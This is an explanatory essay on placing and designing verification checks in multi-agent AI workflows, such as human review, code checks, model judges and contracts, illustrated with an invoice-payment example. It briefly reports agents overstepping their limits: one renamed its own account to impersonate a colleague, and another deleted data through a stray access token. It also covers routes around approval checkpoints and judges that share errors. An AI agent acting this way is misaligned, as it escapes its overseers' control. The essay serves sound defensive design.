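Many workflows are not simple chains. Some have a coordinator that hands out the work, some let all the agents talk to one another, and some run agents separately and join their outputs at the end.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements with a single agent across 260 configurations, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. It reports the following "error amplification", where a single agent scores 1.

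| Arrangement | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|
| Separate agents, outputs joined without comparison | 17.2 |
| Agents that all talk to one another | 7.8 |
| Coordinator, with some talk between agents | 5.1 |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 |

The 17-fold figure in the first row estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers; the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the arrangements, the amplification score did not significantly predict performance. The type of task mattered far more. A coordinator improved results by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, but worsened them by 50.3% on a planning task whose steps depend on one another.

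*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of coordinators. It models errors like an infection, with agents passing an error on at rate *β* and recovering at rate *δ*. An error grows at first if *β·ρ(A) > δ*, where *ρ(A)* measures how strongly the pattern of connections between agents amplifies errors. In the experiments, errors quickly reached nearly every agent when messages went through a hub or the agents were highly connected, and built up more slowly in decentralised groups. But in the tests by Yu and colleagues, one of the worst drops in accuracy occurred in a mesh of interconnected agents, where an error in the shared input cut one model's accuracy from 38% to 8%. With a feedback arrangement, the same model's accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%.

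No arrangement is safest across these studies, partly because they measure different things: extra work, how fast errors spread, and final accuracy. The results on hubs are easier to reconcile. A coordinator that tests what it receives can stop an error before it reaches the other agents, while one that only forwards messages passes the error to all of them. A hub is therefore a good place for a check, which is consistent with how Sherlock prioritizes checks at steps that merge many inputs.

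When a check finds a problem, the agent whose output changed the most may only be passing on another agent's mistake. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it. Picking the agent whose output changed the most was correct 43% of the time. Subtracting the change each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%.

### Running ahead and rolling back

A check delays the steps after it, and because most checks end in approval, much of that waiting is unnecessary. Sherlock therefore lets the next steps start while the check is still running. If the check passes, the workflow keeps their results. If it fails, the system discards those results, returns to the step that failed, and continues from the corrected output.

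Running ahead wastes computing only when the check fails. Let *m* be the probability that the checker agrees with the original output. For a given step, Ro and colleagues put the expected cost at:

***(1 − m) · Σ (cost of running each later step + cost of checking it)***

The sum covers the later steps that can finish before the verdict arrives, and the user can limit it. On the three test sets, this cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22%, 31% and 49%.

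The system also has to decide whether a revised output differs enough to justify starting again. For ordinary text, Sherlock measures how many words the two versions share in the same order. That measure was no better than chance for code and mathematics, so the system always starts again for those. A payment workflow should also always start again, since $1,600 and $1,200 differ by only one character.

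The formula is safe only if discarding a result undoes its effects. Suppose the agents fill in the bank form and draft the email while a clerk reviews a proposed payment, at an illustrative cost of 10 cents. The clerk stops 60% of the 2% of payments that are wrong, so *1 − m* is 1.2%, ignoring false stops, and the expected waste is about a tenth of a cent per payment. If the agents also send the payment, each rejection costs $400 and the expected loss is $4.80 per payment, which cancels the review's entire expected saving. The agents can therefore prepare the payment during the review, but sending the bank instruction and the email has to wait for the clerk's decision.

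Rolling back an agent after money has moved can itself cause harm. Wang and colleagues cite work on current agent frameworks in which a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. Conventional software guards against this by giving each request a key, so that the recipient ignores any repeat with the same key. But a restored agent writes its request again, so a key based on the wording may no longer match. Basing the key on something fixed, such as the supplier and invoice number, avoids that problem.

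Returning the agents to an earlier state often doesn't fix a failure, even when the workflow has had no outside effects. Restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the false information. If the clerk rejects the $1,600 payment, the workflow should delete that amount and read the invoice again, because asking the proposing agent to try again with the same fields will probably produce the same payment with a different explanation.

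### Checking the plan, each action or the result

A check can examine what the agents intend to do, each thing they are about to do, or what they have done.

| Check | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood task, a missing step, a proposed action outside the task | Misread data, or actions that depart from the plan |
| Each action, before it runs | A wrong amount or payee, an action the task doesn't permit | Work that never happens, or harm spread over many acceptable actions |
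| The finished result | Missing work, and errors from any step that are still visible | Effects that have already occurred |

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how checks on plans, actions and results differ. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. This plan was fine. But the agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A check on actions could have stopped the renaming, which was outside the task. It would not have stopped the waiting, because each turn looked harmless. A check on the result would have found that the agent had copied nothing, but only after 22 minutes, and it might have missed the renamed account.

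Plan checks work best when the reviewer compares the plan with the original request. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task altogether, so the team worked on the wrong question from the start. Every later action could still be reasonable for the task the team thought it had.

Some failures appear only at the end of a workflow. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those runs, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so checks on the individual agents would have missed it.

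For a consequential step, the action check is the most important one to keep, because it is the last point at which someone can see the exact details and still stop the action. How reliably people reject bad plans or actions is a separate question. For other steps, *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of workflow design (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), recommends meaningful checks that use few resources, placed before resource-intensive work. In a coding workflow, that means running the unit tests before a long round of debugging. A resource-intensive check after every retrieval or formatting step may add delay without improving the result.

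### What factories learned about inspection stations

Operations researchers studied the same problem for production lines decades ago. A product passes through several stages, any of which can damage it. Inspecting early avoids further work on a defective item but misses any damage done in later stages.

*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, from 1964, treated both where to inspect and how much to inspect as choices. It showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when a factory inspects either every item or none at each stage. The factory can search these combinations efficiently by working through the line one stage at a time. The method applies when the factory must meet a fixed quality level, or when the cost of defects that leave the factory rises in proportion to their number.

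Based on the invoice figures, each review brings a net gain of $2.80 on average. If every additional review adds the same amount, the company should review all comparable payments, whereas it should review none if each review lost money on average.

Later work dropped the assumption of a perfect inspector. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, from 1974, found that the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, has one range of conditions for inspecting the work and another for letting it pass. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, from 1982, covered inspectors with constant error rates and inspectors whose performance varies unpredictably. It chose inspection locations based on the cost per good unit accepted by the customer, including the cost of the inspector's mistakes.

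In agent workflows, the proportional-cost assumption fails most obviously when the checker is a person. In the earlier example, where a clerk's catch rate falls with volume, reviewing the 3,000 largest payments gains at least $8,400 a month, while reviewing all 10,000 loses $4,000, so the best amount of review is somewhere between none and all. Unlike machines on a production line, a later agent may also repair a defect or rewrite it into a form that is harder to recognise. The factory results are a sound starting point for checks by program, whose cost per item and catch rate stay much the same at any volume.

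### Finding paths around the checkpoint

Even a well-placed check covers only the work that passes through it. Suppose the invoice company adds a branch for urgent invoices, and a developer connects it directly to the payment step, bypassing the clerk's approval. The clerk continues to approve ordinary payments, and tests that use only ordinary invoices still pass.

*Agentproof* looks for this kind of mistake before anyone runs the workflow. It reads the workflow's definition from any of four common agent frameworks and turns it into a graph, with each step labelled as a model call, a tool, a human step and so on. To test whether a person must approve a payment, it removes all the human steps from the graph and searches for a remaining route from the start to the payment tool. If it finds one, that route bypasses human approval, and *Agentproof* can print it to show the developer which connection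 to change. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

The researchers tried the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, including known bad patterns. Ten had no human step, though the researchers judged that some of these had such low stakes that they arguably didn't need one. This count comes from a simpler test that checks only whether a human step exists somewhere in the workflow, so the test would pass the invoice workflow despite its urgent branch. Separately, five workflows had structural faults. In one, an agent drafted replies to normal-priority emails, but nothing connected the draft to the sending step, so the replies never went out. Because the researchers deliberately included faulty examples, the counts show what the tool can detect but provide little evidence of how common these faults are in companies.

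The result also depends on correct labels. In the LangGraph framework, *Agentproof* identifies a human step by looking for the word "human" in its name. It would classify a step called "manager approval" as a model call and raise a false alarm. An automated step with "human" in its name would be worse, because it could make an unguarded path look safe.

The tool can also test the order of events, but the rule must be worded carefully. One of its sample rules for software releases requires an approval to follow a deployment. Under the tool's definition, an approval given after the release would satisfy that rule, even though it would come too late to prevent anything. The removal test works better for a checkpoint because it requires the human step to come before the action on every route.

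Both tests cover only the routes in the workflow's definition, which would not have included the stray token in the PocketOS case. A team that relies on a graph test also has to make sure the payment tool is the only way to reach the bank, and rerun the test whenever the workflow changes.

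## Choosing between measurement, code, a second model and a person

Once a team has placed a check and closed the routes around it, it has to choose whether an external measurement, ordinary code, a second model or a person will do the checking. One step can need several of these because it can raise several questions. For a proposed payment, a measurement can show whether the amount equals the order total that a human buyer entered. Code can check whether the account number has the right number of digits. A second model can read the supplier's letter and judge whether it explains a price rise. A person should decide whether to pay a supplier that the company is suing.

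### How the four checkers compare

| Checker | What it can decide | Cost and speed | Typical error | Independence from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External measurement | Whether the output agrees with a recorded or observable fact | Usually cheap and fast to run, sometimes expensive to set up | Passes an output that is wrong in a respect nobody measured | High, if no agent can edit the source |
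| Code | Whether the output has the right form and obeys a stated rule | Almost free, immediate | Passes any fault the rule doesn't express | High for the rule, but the agent may supply the data |
| Second model | Whether a text supports a conclusion or an explanation makes sense | One or more model calls, seconds to minutes | Accepts a fluent mistake, or raises an objection nobody can meet | Often low |
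| Person | Whether the organisation wants the action, and cases no rule foresaw | Minutes ($2 in the invoice example) | Overlooks errors, and decides similar cases differently | High only if the person sees the original evidence |

Measurement and code checks are easy to confuse because a program usually does both, but they differ in where the reference value comes from. For example, a program might compare the proposed amount with the order total. If it reads the total from the buyer's record, it is measuring. If it reads the total from the matching agent's summary, it tests only whether two agents' outputs are consistent.

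"A second model" also covers several methods. In their study of where to place checks, Ro and colleagues also compared five of these methods. A model can revise its own answer, a stronger model can criticise it, a system can sample several answers and take the most common, a judge model can compare answers, or models can debate. The method that gave the best value differed even between tasks of the same type. On tasks that involved tools, some methods left only 10% to 13% of outputs unchanged. When a checker rewrites that many outputs, its versions need to be checked too.

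### What VReAct requires of a check

The separate checker and the binding verdict that mark a real checkpoint come from VReAct, Afoud and Wu's September 2026 design for agents with built-in checks. VReAct sets two further conditions:

- **Pairing:** each checker examines one level of the task (a single step, the assembled results or the final answer), so a rejection helps locate the fault.
- **Bounded termination:** retries have a limit. When they run out, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

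In the invoice workflow, the last condition sends an invoice with no matching order to a clerk with the reason "no order found". Without a limit, the matching agent could keep searching until it accepted a poor match.

The pilot used five questions, each requiring four linked facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. Every configuration ran on the same small open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
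|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with code checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Code checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Code checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The plain agents never finished on their own but kept calling tools until they reached a step limit or the model provider cut them off. The agent with code checks either answered or declined and gave a reason, which makes it much easier to use in a larger workflow.

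The eight correct runs are weaker evidence than they appear. The second pass through the questions reproduced the first exactly, so the runs amount to four correct answers out of five. The agents with code checks also had loop controls, including one that blocked identical repeated actions. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone may have prevented the endless tool calls. No configuration gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot could not test whether the checks stop errors like the $1,600 payment.

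It did report the code checks and the model judges separately. Code checks rejected 24 outputs, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The model judges ran in fewer cases and rejected three answers, one of which was replaced by an answer that passed. A separate judge reviewed five plans and rejected them all because they did not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan could do.

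The judges' one successful correction involved an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Three lines of code were later enough to catch the same fault. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest using a model judge while building a workflow, writing a code check for each fault it catches repeatedly, and keeping the judge in live use only for questions of meaning. Some evidence that those questions need a judge comes from informal trials with larger models, in which a judge rejected fluent answers that had passed every code check but lacked support.

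One failed question, which asked for the son of an explorer, shows why pairing matters. One step returned the wrong navigator, and the next step used that name. The code checks passed both results because each was a real name from the source text. A checker for the assembled results could have caught that a step that needed a region had received a person, but the pilot had no such checker.

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

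The judges in the pilot used the same model and settings as the agent and read the same tool results. Afoud and Wu conclude that such a judge is least reliable in the same cases as the agent. Using a different company's model may not fully solve this, because the errors of different models also overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model that graded others overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

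The overlap determines how much a second opinion is worth. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

***p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))***

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%, 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% get past both, even though each model is as accurate as before.

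Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. With classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. When the models gave written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. That figure would be much lower for invoices, because half of the paired test claims were false, while only 2% of the example payments are wrong. The models also judged fixed statements, and a model that checks another model's own text may share even more of its errors.

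Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers, by separately asking each model to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The invoice company could do this with "the amount matches the order" and "the amount differs from the order". In the experiments on written verdicts, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. It misses the rest because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is still consistent.

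Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. For *k* judges with average error correlation *φ*, the number of effectively independent votes is *k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)*. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements.

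*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote could not reliably identify it.

| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
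| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a team may not know in advance which model will be best. But Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that voting also has a ceiling. If all the models are wrong on the same share *β* of the questions, no vote or choice among their answers can be right more often than *1 − β*. Among 67 models from 21 providers, *β* was 7.9% on a programming test and 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, though the mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems. Chen also found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

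*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies. As a rough comparison, it cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Because the models' errors are so correlated, their agreement at a checkpoint is only a weak reason to skip human review, though disagreement is a good reason to call a person.

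### What passing tests leave open

External measurement avoids much of this shared error, but it checks only what somebody designed it to check. In programming, the usual measurement is a test suite, a set of programs that run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared this measurement with the judgement of people responsible for the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Others worked but were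 too verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Their standards may have changed since then, but the result is still a reason not to treat one reviewer's decision as the truth. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025, so the study is better evidence of what the tests missed than of what current agents can do.

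Tests can also block good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests checked for details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct code. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. Human engineers named this lack of coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for a process that relied on AI agents and a researcher's final judgement. Before using a test suite as a checkpoint, a team should try it on some work known to be good and some known to be bad.

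### When a proof is right and the statement is wrong

Mathematics has an unusually strict form of measurement. In the language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release came with rules for revising the papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

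Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean is good at catching sign errors, because a step that relies on the wrong sign normally won't follow from the one before. But the three withdrawals resulted from one mistake, so they are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the papers without code.

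A proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the paper claims. According to a passage of the post quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a narrower result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

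The checker can also have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Xena recommends a set of tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Faults are more concerning when other work builds on the code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to translate mathematics into languages like Lean but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

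*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a slower process that keeps people at fixed stages. Agents translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. They extract each formula, check that the Lean statement has the right meaning, and only then prove it. A formula that fails at any stage goes into a document with the reason for its failure. Other agents fix the simple cases, and experts decide the hard ones. Only a person may approve a statement that has failed a check, for instance because the book contains a misprint. The process covered about 1,000 entries in two person-months.

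The verification stage combines three checks:

- **Meaning:** one model compares the Lean statement with the source. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and a judge compares that translation with the source.
- **Numbers:** a program calculates both sides of the formula at sample points.
- **Emptiness:** a program looks for theorems that say nothing. One method replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

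Mei and Douglas tested this combination on 471 statements, 289 of them wrong, and compared it with single models as judges.

| Checker | Wrong statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks combined | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% | 12.1% |

Compared with GPT-5.5 alone, the combined checks accepted 23 fewer wrong statements and flagged 50 more correct ones. That is about two extra false stops for every extra error caught, which is worthwhile for a library that others will build on but not where delays do serious harm. Some of the wrong statements were made by altering correct ones to resemble the project's past errors, which may favour the checks developed from those errors. But the combined checks also accepted the smallest share of wrong statements on two sets of problems from other researchers.

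One of those sets allows a comparison between measurement and model judgement. The numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct in the set, and expert review found a real defect in all 41. The checks on meaning flagged 50 such statements, and 25 were false alarms. The numerical check has narrower coverage, though, because it works only on formulas a program can evaluate.

In two cases, every model judge approved a defective statement. One was a Lean theorem that listed a function's zeros in order of their real part, where the book orders them by absolute value. No list could satisfy that assumption together with the others, so the theorem was empty even though its proof was valid. Only the emptiness check found the problem. The other was an accurate translation of a false claim in the source. The judges had checked only whether the two texts agreed, but the numerical check found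 a function for which the claim was false. An accurate transcription of an invoice with an inflated price would also pass a comparison of texts.

### Putting the checks in layers

The order of checks has a large effect on their cost. Suppose the invoice company adds a ledger match, a program that compares every proposed payment with the orders, supplier accounts and past payments in its accounting records. In this illustration the match catches 70% of the errors, and its running cost is negligible. A clerk then handles whatever it stops, at $2 per case. Ignoring false stops, and assuming the clerk resolves the stopped cases correctly, the monthly figures are:

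| Arrangement | Escaped errors | Loss from them | Cost of clerk's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 200 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Clerk reviews everything | 80 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| Ledger match only | 60 | $24,000 | $280 | $24,280 |
| Ledger match, then clerk reviews everything | 24 | $9,600 | $20,000 | $29,600 |

After the match, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%. Reviewing one of the remaining payments costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $1.44 (0.6 × 0.006 × $400). Reviewing every invoice would still stop 36 errors, but it would now cost more than it saves. If a wrong payment loses its full value, the invoice amount above which human review is worth its cost rises from about $167 to about $556 ($2 divided by 0.6 × 0.006).

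This assumes that the clerk still catches 60% of what the match misses, which is probably optimistic because the match removes the obvious discrepancies, which the clerk would also have found most easily. The match misses 30% of the errors and the clerk misses 40%, so if their misses were independent, 12% of the errors would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula for shared errors gives about 19%. The clerk would then catch only about 38% of the errors that the match misses, and the threshold would rise to about $890. Showing the clerk evidence that the match doesn't use, such as the delivery note, should reduce this overlap.

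A second model can be useful between the two, even if it misses most errors. Suppose it reads each remaining payment for 5 cents and sends suspicious ones to the clerk. If it flags 30% of the 60 remaining errors and the clerk stops 60% of those, the company avoids about $4,300 in losses a month. The model costs about $500, and the rest would cover roughly 1,900 reviews, so the arrangement saves money as long as the model flags fewer than about 19% of payments. In this role the model can only add reviews, so a mistake it shares with the other agents cannot remove a check that a payment would otherwise have had.

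## Writing a verification contract between agents

A verification contract defines what a correct payment looks like and which records must come with it. A ledger match, a second model or a clerk can't check a payment until somebody has made those decisions. The contract's notation comes from Hoare's logic for ordinary programs and helps explain why a hand-over between agents needs a check that a hand-over between two pieces of code can sometimes omit.

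### What the notation means for a model call

In its modern form, Hoare's notation is *{P} C {Q}*, where *P* is the precondition, *C* is the command and *Q* is the postcondition. For a function that adds up an invoice, *P* might be that every line has a price, and *Q* that the result equals the sum of those prices.

Two steps fit together when the first one's postcondition is the second one's precondition:

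***{P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} together give {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}***

*R* is the condition that the hand-over must guarantee. In the invoice workflow, *C₁* proposes a payment, *C₂* makes it, and *R* is that the company owes the proposed amount to the account holder. If *C₁* were ordinary code, a programmer could try to prove that *R* always holds after *C₁* runs, and *C₂* could then rely on *R*.

Weng and colleagues write a model call as *C = M(π(x))*. The program puts its data *x* into a prompt template *π*, and the model *M* returns a reply *C*. This expression doesn't determine what the reply will be, so a thousand test runs would estimate the error rate but guarantee nothing about the next run. *R* therefore holds only if something tests the reply and stops the workflow when the test fails.

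Even then, the guarantee covers only what the test checks. The notation guarantees nothing if *C* never finishes, so a contract for agents also needs a time limit.

### Three levels of assurance

A condition in a contract can range from a request that an agent can ignore to a limit that is physically impossible to break. Weng and colleagues rank three assurance levels by what it takes to break them. The table applies all three to an example rule that agents may not pay more than $10,000 at a time.

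| Assurance level | The $10,000 rule at this level | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The instructions tell the agent not to propose more than $10,000 | A model error, or text in the input that redirects the model |
| Checked by code | The payment program rejects any larger proposal | A bug in the check |
| Impossible for lack of capability | The agents can use only a bank account with a $10,000 limit per transfer | Nothing, as long as the agents have no other account |

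A request in the prompt is enough when a breach would do little harm, as with a clumsy explanation in a payment proposal. It is sometimes the only option, because code cannot test whether an explanation is clear. If a breach would matter and code can detect it, code should check for it. Repeating the condition in the prompt is still useful, since an agent given the rule is more likely to satisfy it the first time, but repeating it does not guarantee compliance.

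The highest level suits serious actions that the agent never needs for its task. An agent that proposes payments has no reason to edit suppliers' bank details, so it should have read-only access to them. The PocketOS deletion shows that removing a capability works only if the agent cannot get it back through a stray access token.

Access also has to narrow as work passes down a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent that delegates part of its task should grant only the access that part requires. Its example is a token that gives read-only access to a single project folder. Each later agent can add restrictions before passing the token on.

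### The parts of a contract

*Software Delegation Contracts* divides a contract for a coding agent into four parts: the task, the authority, the work package and the acceptance context. A contract between agents needs a little more detail, but everything in it fits under those headings.

| Part | In a coding contract | To add for a hand-over between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Objective, scope, non-goals and success criteria | Preconditions, and postconditions on form and on meaning |
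| Authority | Files the agent may change, commands it may run, forbidden actions | Access to records, accounts and other agents |
| Work package | The finished work, with changed files, commands, test results and known limitations | The original records behind each claim |
| Acceptance context | Who reviews the work, and against what criteria | A time limit, and what follows a failure |

Postconditions can cover the output's form, meaning whether the next program can use it (for example, whether the amount is a number), or its meaning, which is whether it is correct (for example, whether the amount matches the order). If the order is for a different amount, "1600.00" passes the first kind but fails the second.

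Weng and colleagues used three criteria for admitting a condition to a contract, which also make a good checklist for writing one. The condition must prevent a concrete failure, must not reject any legitimate output, and must not already follow from the other conditions. "The amount equals the order total" meets the first criterion because it would have prevented the $1,600 payment. It fails the second if suppliers sometimes deliver an order in two parts, because it would reject a correct $600 invoice for part of a $1,200 order. A company that accepts part deliveries could instead compare the amount with the value of the goods received, and separately require that all payments on an order stay within its total.

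A precondition can become false while a model writes its reply, which may take seconds or minutes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June. The user changes the date to 21 June while the agent drafts the reservation, and the agent books the 14th even though no component has malfunctioned. A database could normally undo such a conflict, but nobody can undo a sent email or reliably undo a payment.

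To prevent this, the program has to lock the records while the agent works, or check just before acting that nothing the agent relied on has changed. Giving the agent a fixed copy of the records at the start is not enough, because the copy goes out of date too. In Khan's tests, checking at the end added about 8% to token use on one workload and caused no clear increase on the others. Locking raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the baseline with one model and 2.3 times with another. The late check is also more practical for a payment that waits two hours for a clerk, since a lock would stop everyone else from editing the order.

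**Evidence.** The contract should name each record that must accompany the output, because agents may not volunteer it. In the pilot for *Software Delegation Contracts*, agents described the remaining risks of their work only when the contract required it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* sketches a machine-readable version that lists each piece of evidence, the tool that validates it, and whether it needs a signature. An agent that cannot produce the evidence has to decline the task at the start, which wastes less work than discovering the problem at the end.

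**Acceptance.** Someone or something other than the agent that did the work has to accept it. In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system that operates desktop software, each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only a separate verifier can change that status, even if the agent reports that it is done. The "invalidated" status is useful because acceptance may not be final. For example, if the bank rejects an accepted payment, "paid" should become invalid before the supplier gets an email.

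The contract has to limit the number of retries after a failure and state where the case goes next. *Intelligent AI Delegation* bases the response on reversibility: a system may automatically reassign a reversible task, but it should stop the work or bring in a person when a critical, irreversible task fails.

The contract also has to specify what happens when a check breaks. If the order database is unavailable, a payment step that *fails closed* holds the money, and one that *fails open* sends it unchecked. Failing closed is the right default for consequential steps, though an hour-long outage can leave a queue of payments and some late fees. Failing open is reasonable where the loss is small, such as when a spelling checker for internal notes stops working.

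### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

A contract is easier to write for "copy the total from this invoice" than for "handle our suppliers". *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, proposes *contract-first decomposition*, a rule that an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified by an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

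The invoice company can divide "handle this invoice" into reading, matching, proposing, paying and notifying. A program can check the proposal against the buyer's order and the notification against the bank's ledger. The paper lets small tasks skip the procedure when the contract and its checks would cost more than the task is worth.

Some valuable work is hard to split this way. Suppose an agent has to recommend whether a company should replace its main supplier. The company can check the price comparison, the delivery records and the contract terms separately, but the recommendation depends on how much weight each deserves. Further splitting would verify more facts but not that judgement. Splitting can also make the work worse, as it did in the arithmetic experiment described earlier, and agents may deliver only the parts that somebody can test. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026)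 restates the rule and adds that completing a task does not show that the agent handled it well. For example, a full solution to a mathematics problem does not show that the student understood it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* accepts that some tasks, such as designing an appealing logo, need a person to state preferences and give repeated feedback. It suggests an outside auditor for work that the delegating agent cannot judge. It also describes a scheme in which work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a dispute period. Both sides put up money, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that software cannot resolve.

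The dispute period is reasonable for a logo, which the client can send back, but it does little for a payment to a fraudster, who will have moved the money before any panel meets. The proposal is also untested, so nobody knows how often the splitting would succeed. Its most useful part is that a team decides how to verify a result before giving the work to an agent. If no method exists, a person should make the judgement, and no agent should take an irreversible action based on its own answer.

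### When the planning agent writes the tests

Writing a contract for every subtask by hand would take too long if each job needs a different plan. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a planning model writes the contracts. The model splits a task into subtasks, names every input and output, and writes tests for each subtask. The tests are Python code where code can check the result, and otherwise instructions for a model that acts as judge.

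A cheaper model then does each subtask. It receives its instructions and inputs but not the overall task, and its output has to pass every test. By default it gets three attempts, and each retry includes the error messages from earlier attempts. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again, for up to five rounds, after which the system reports failure.

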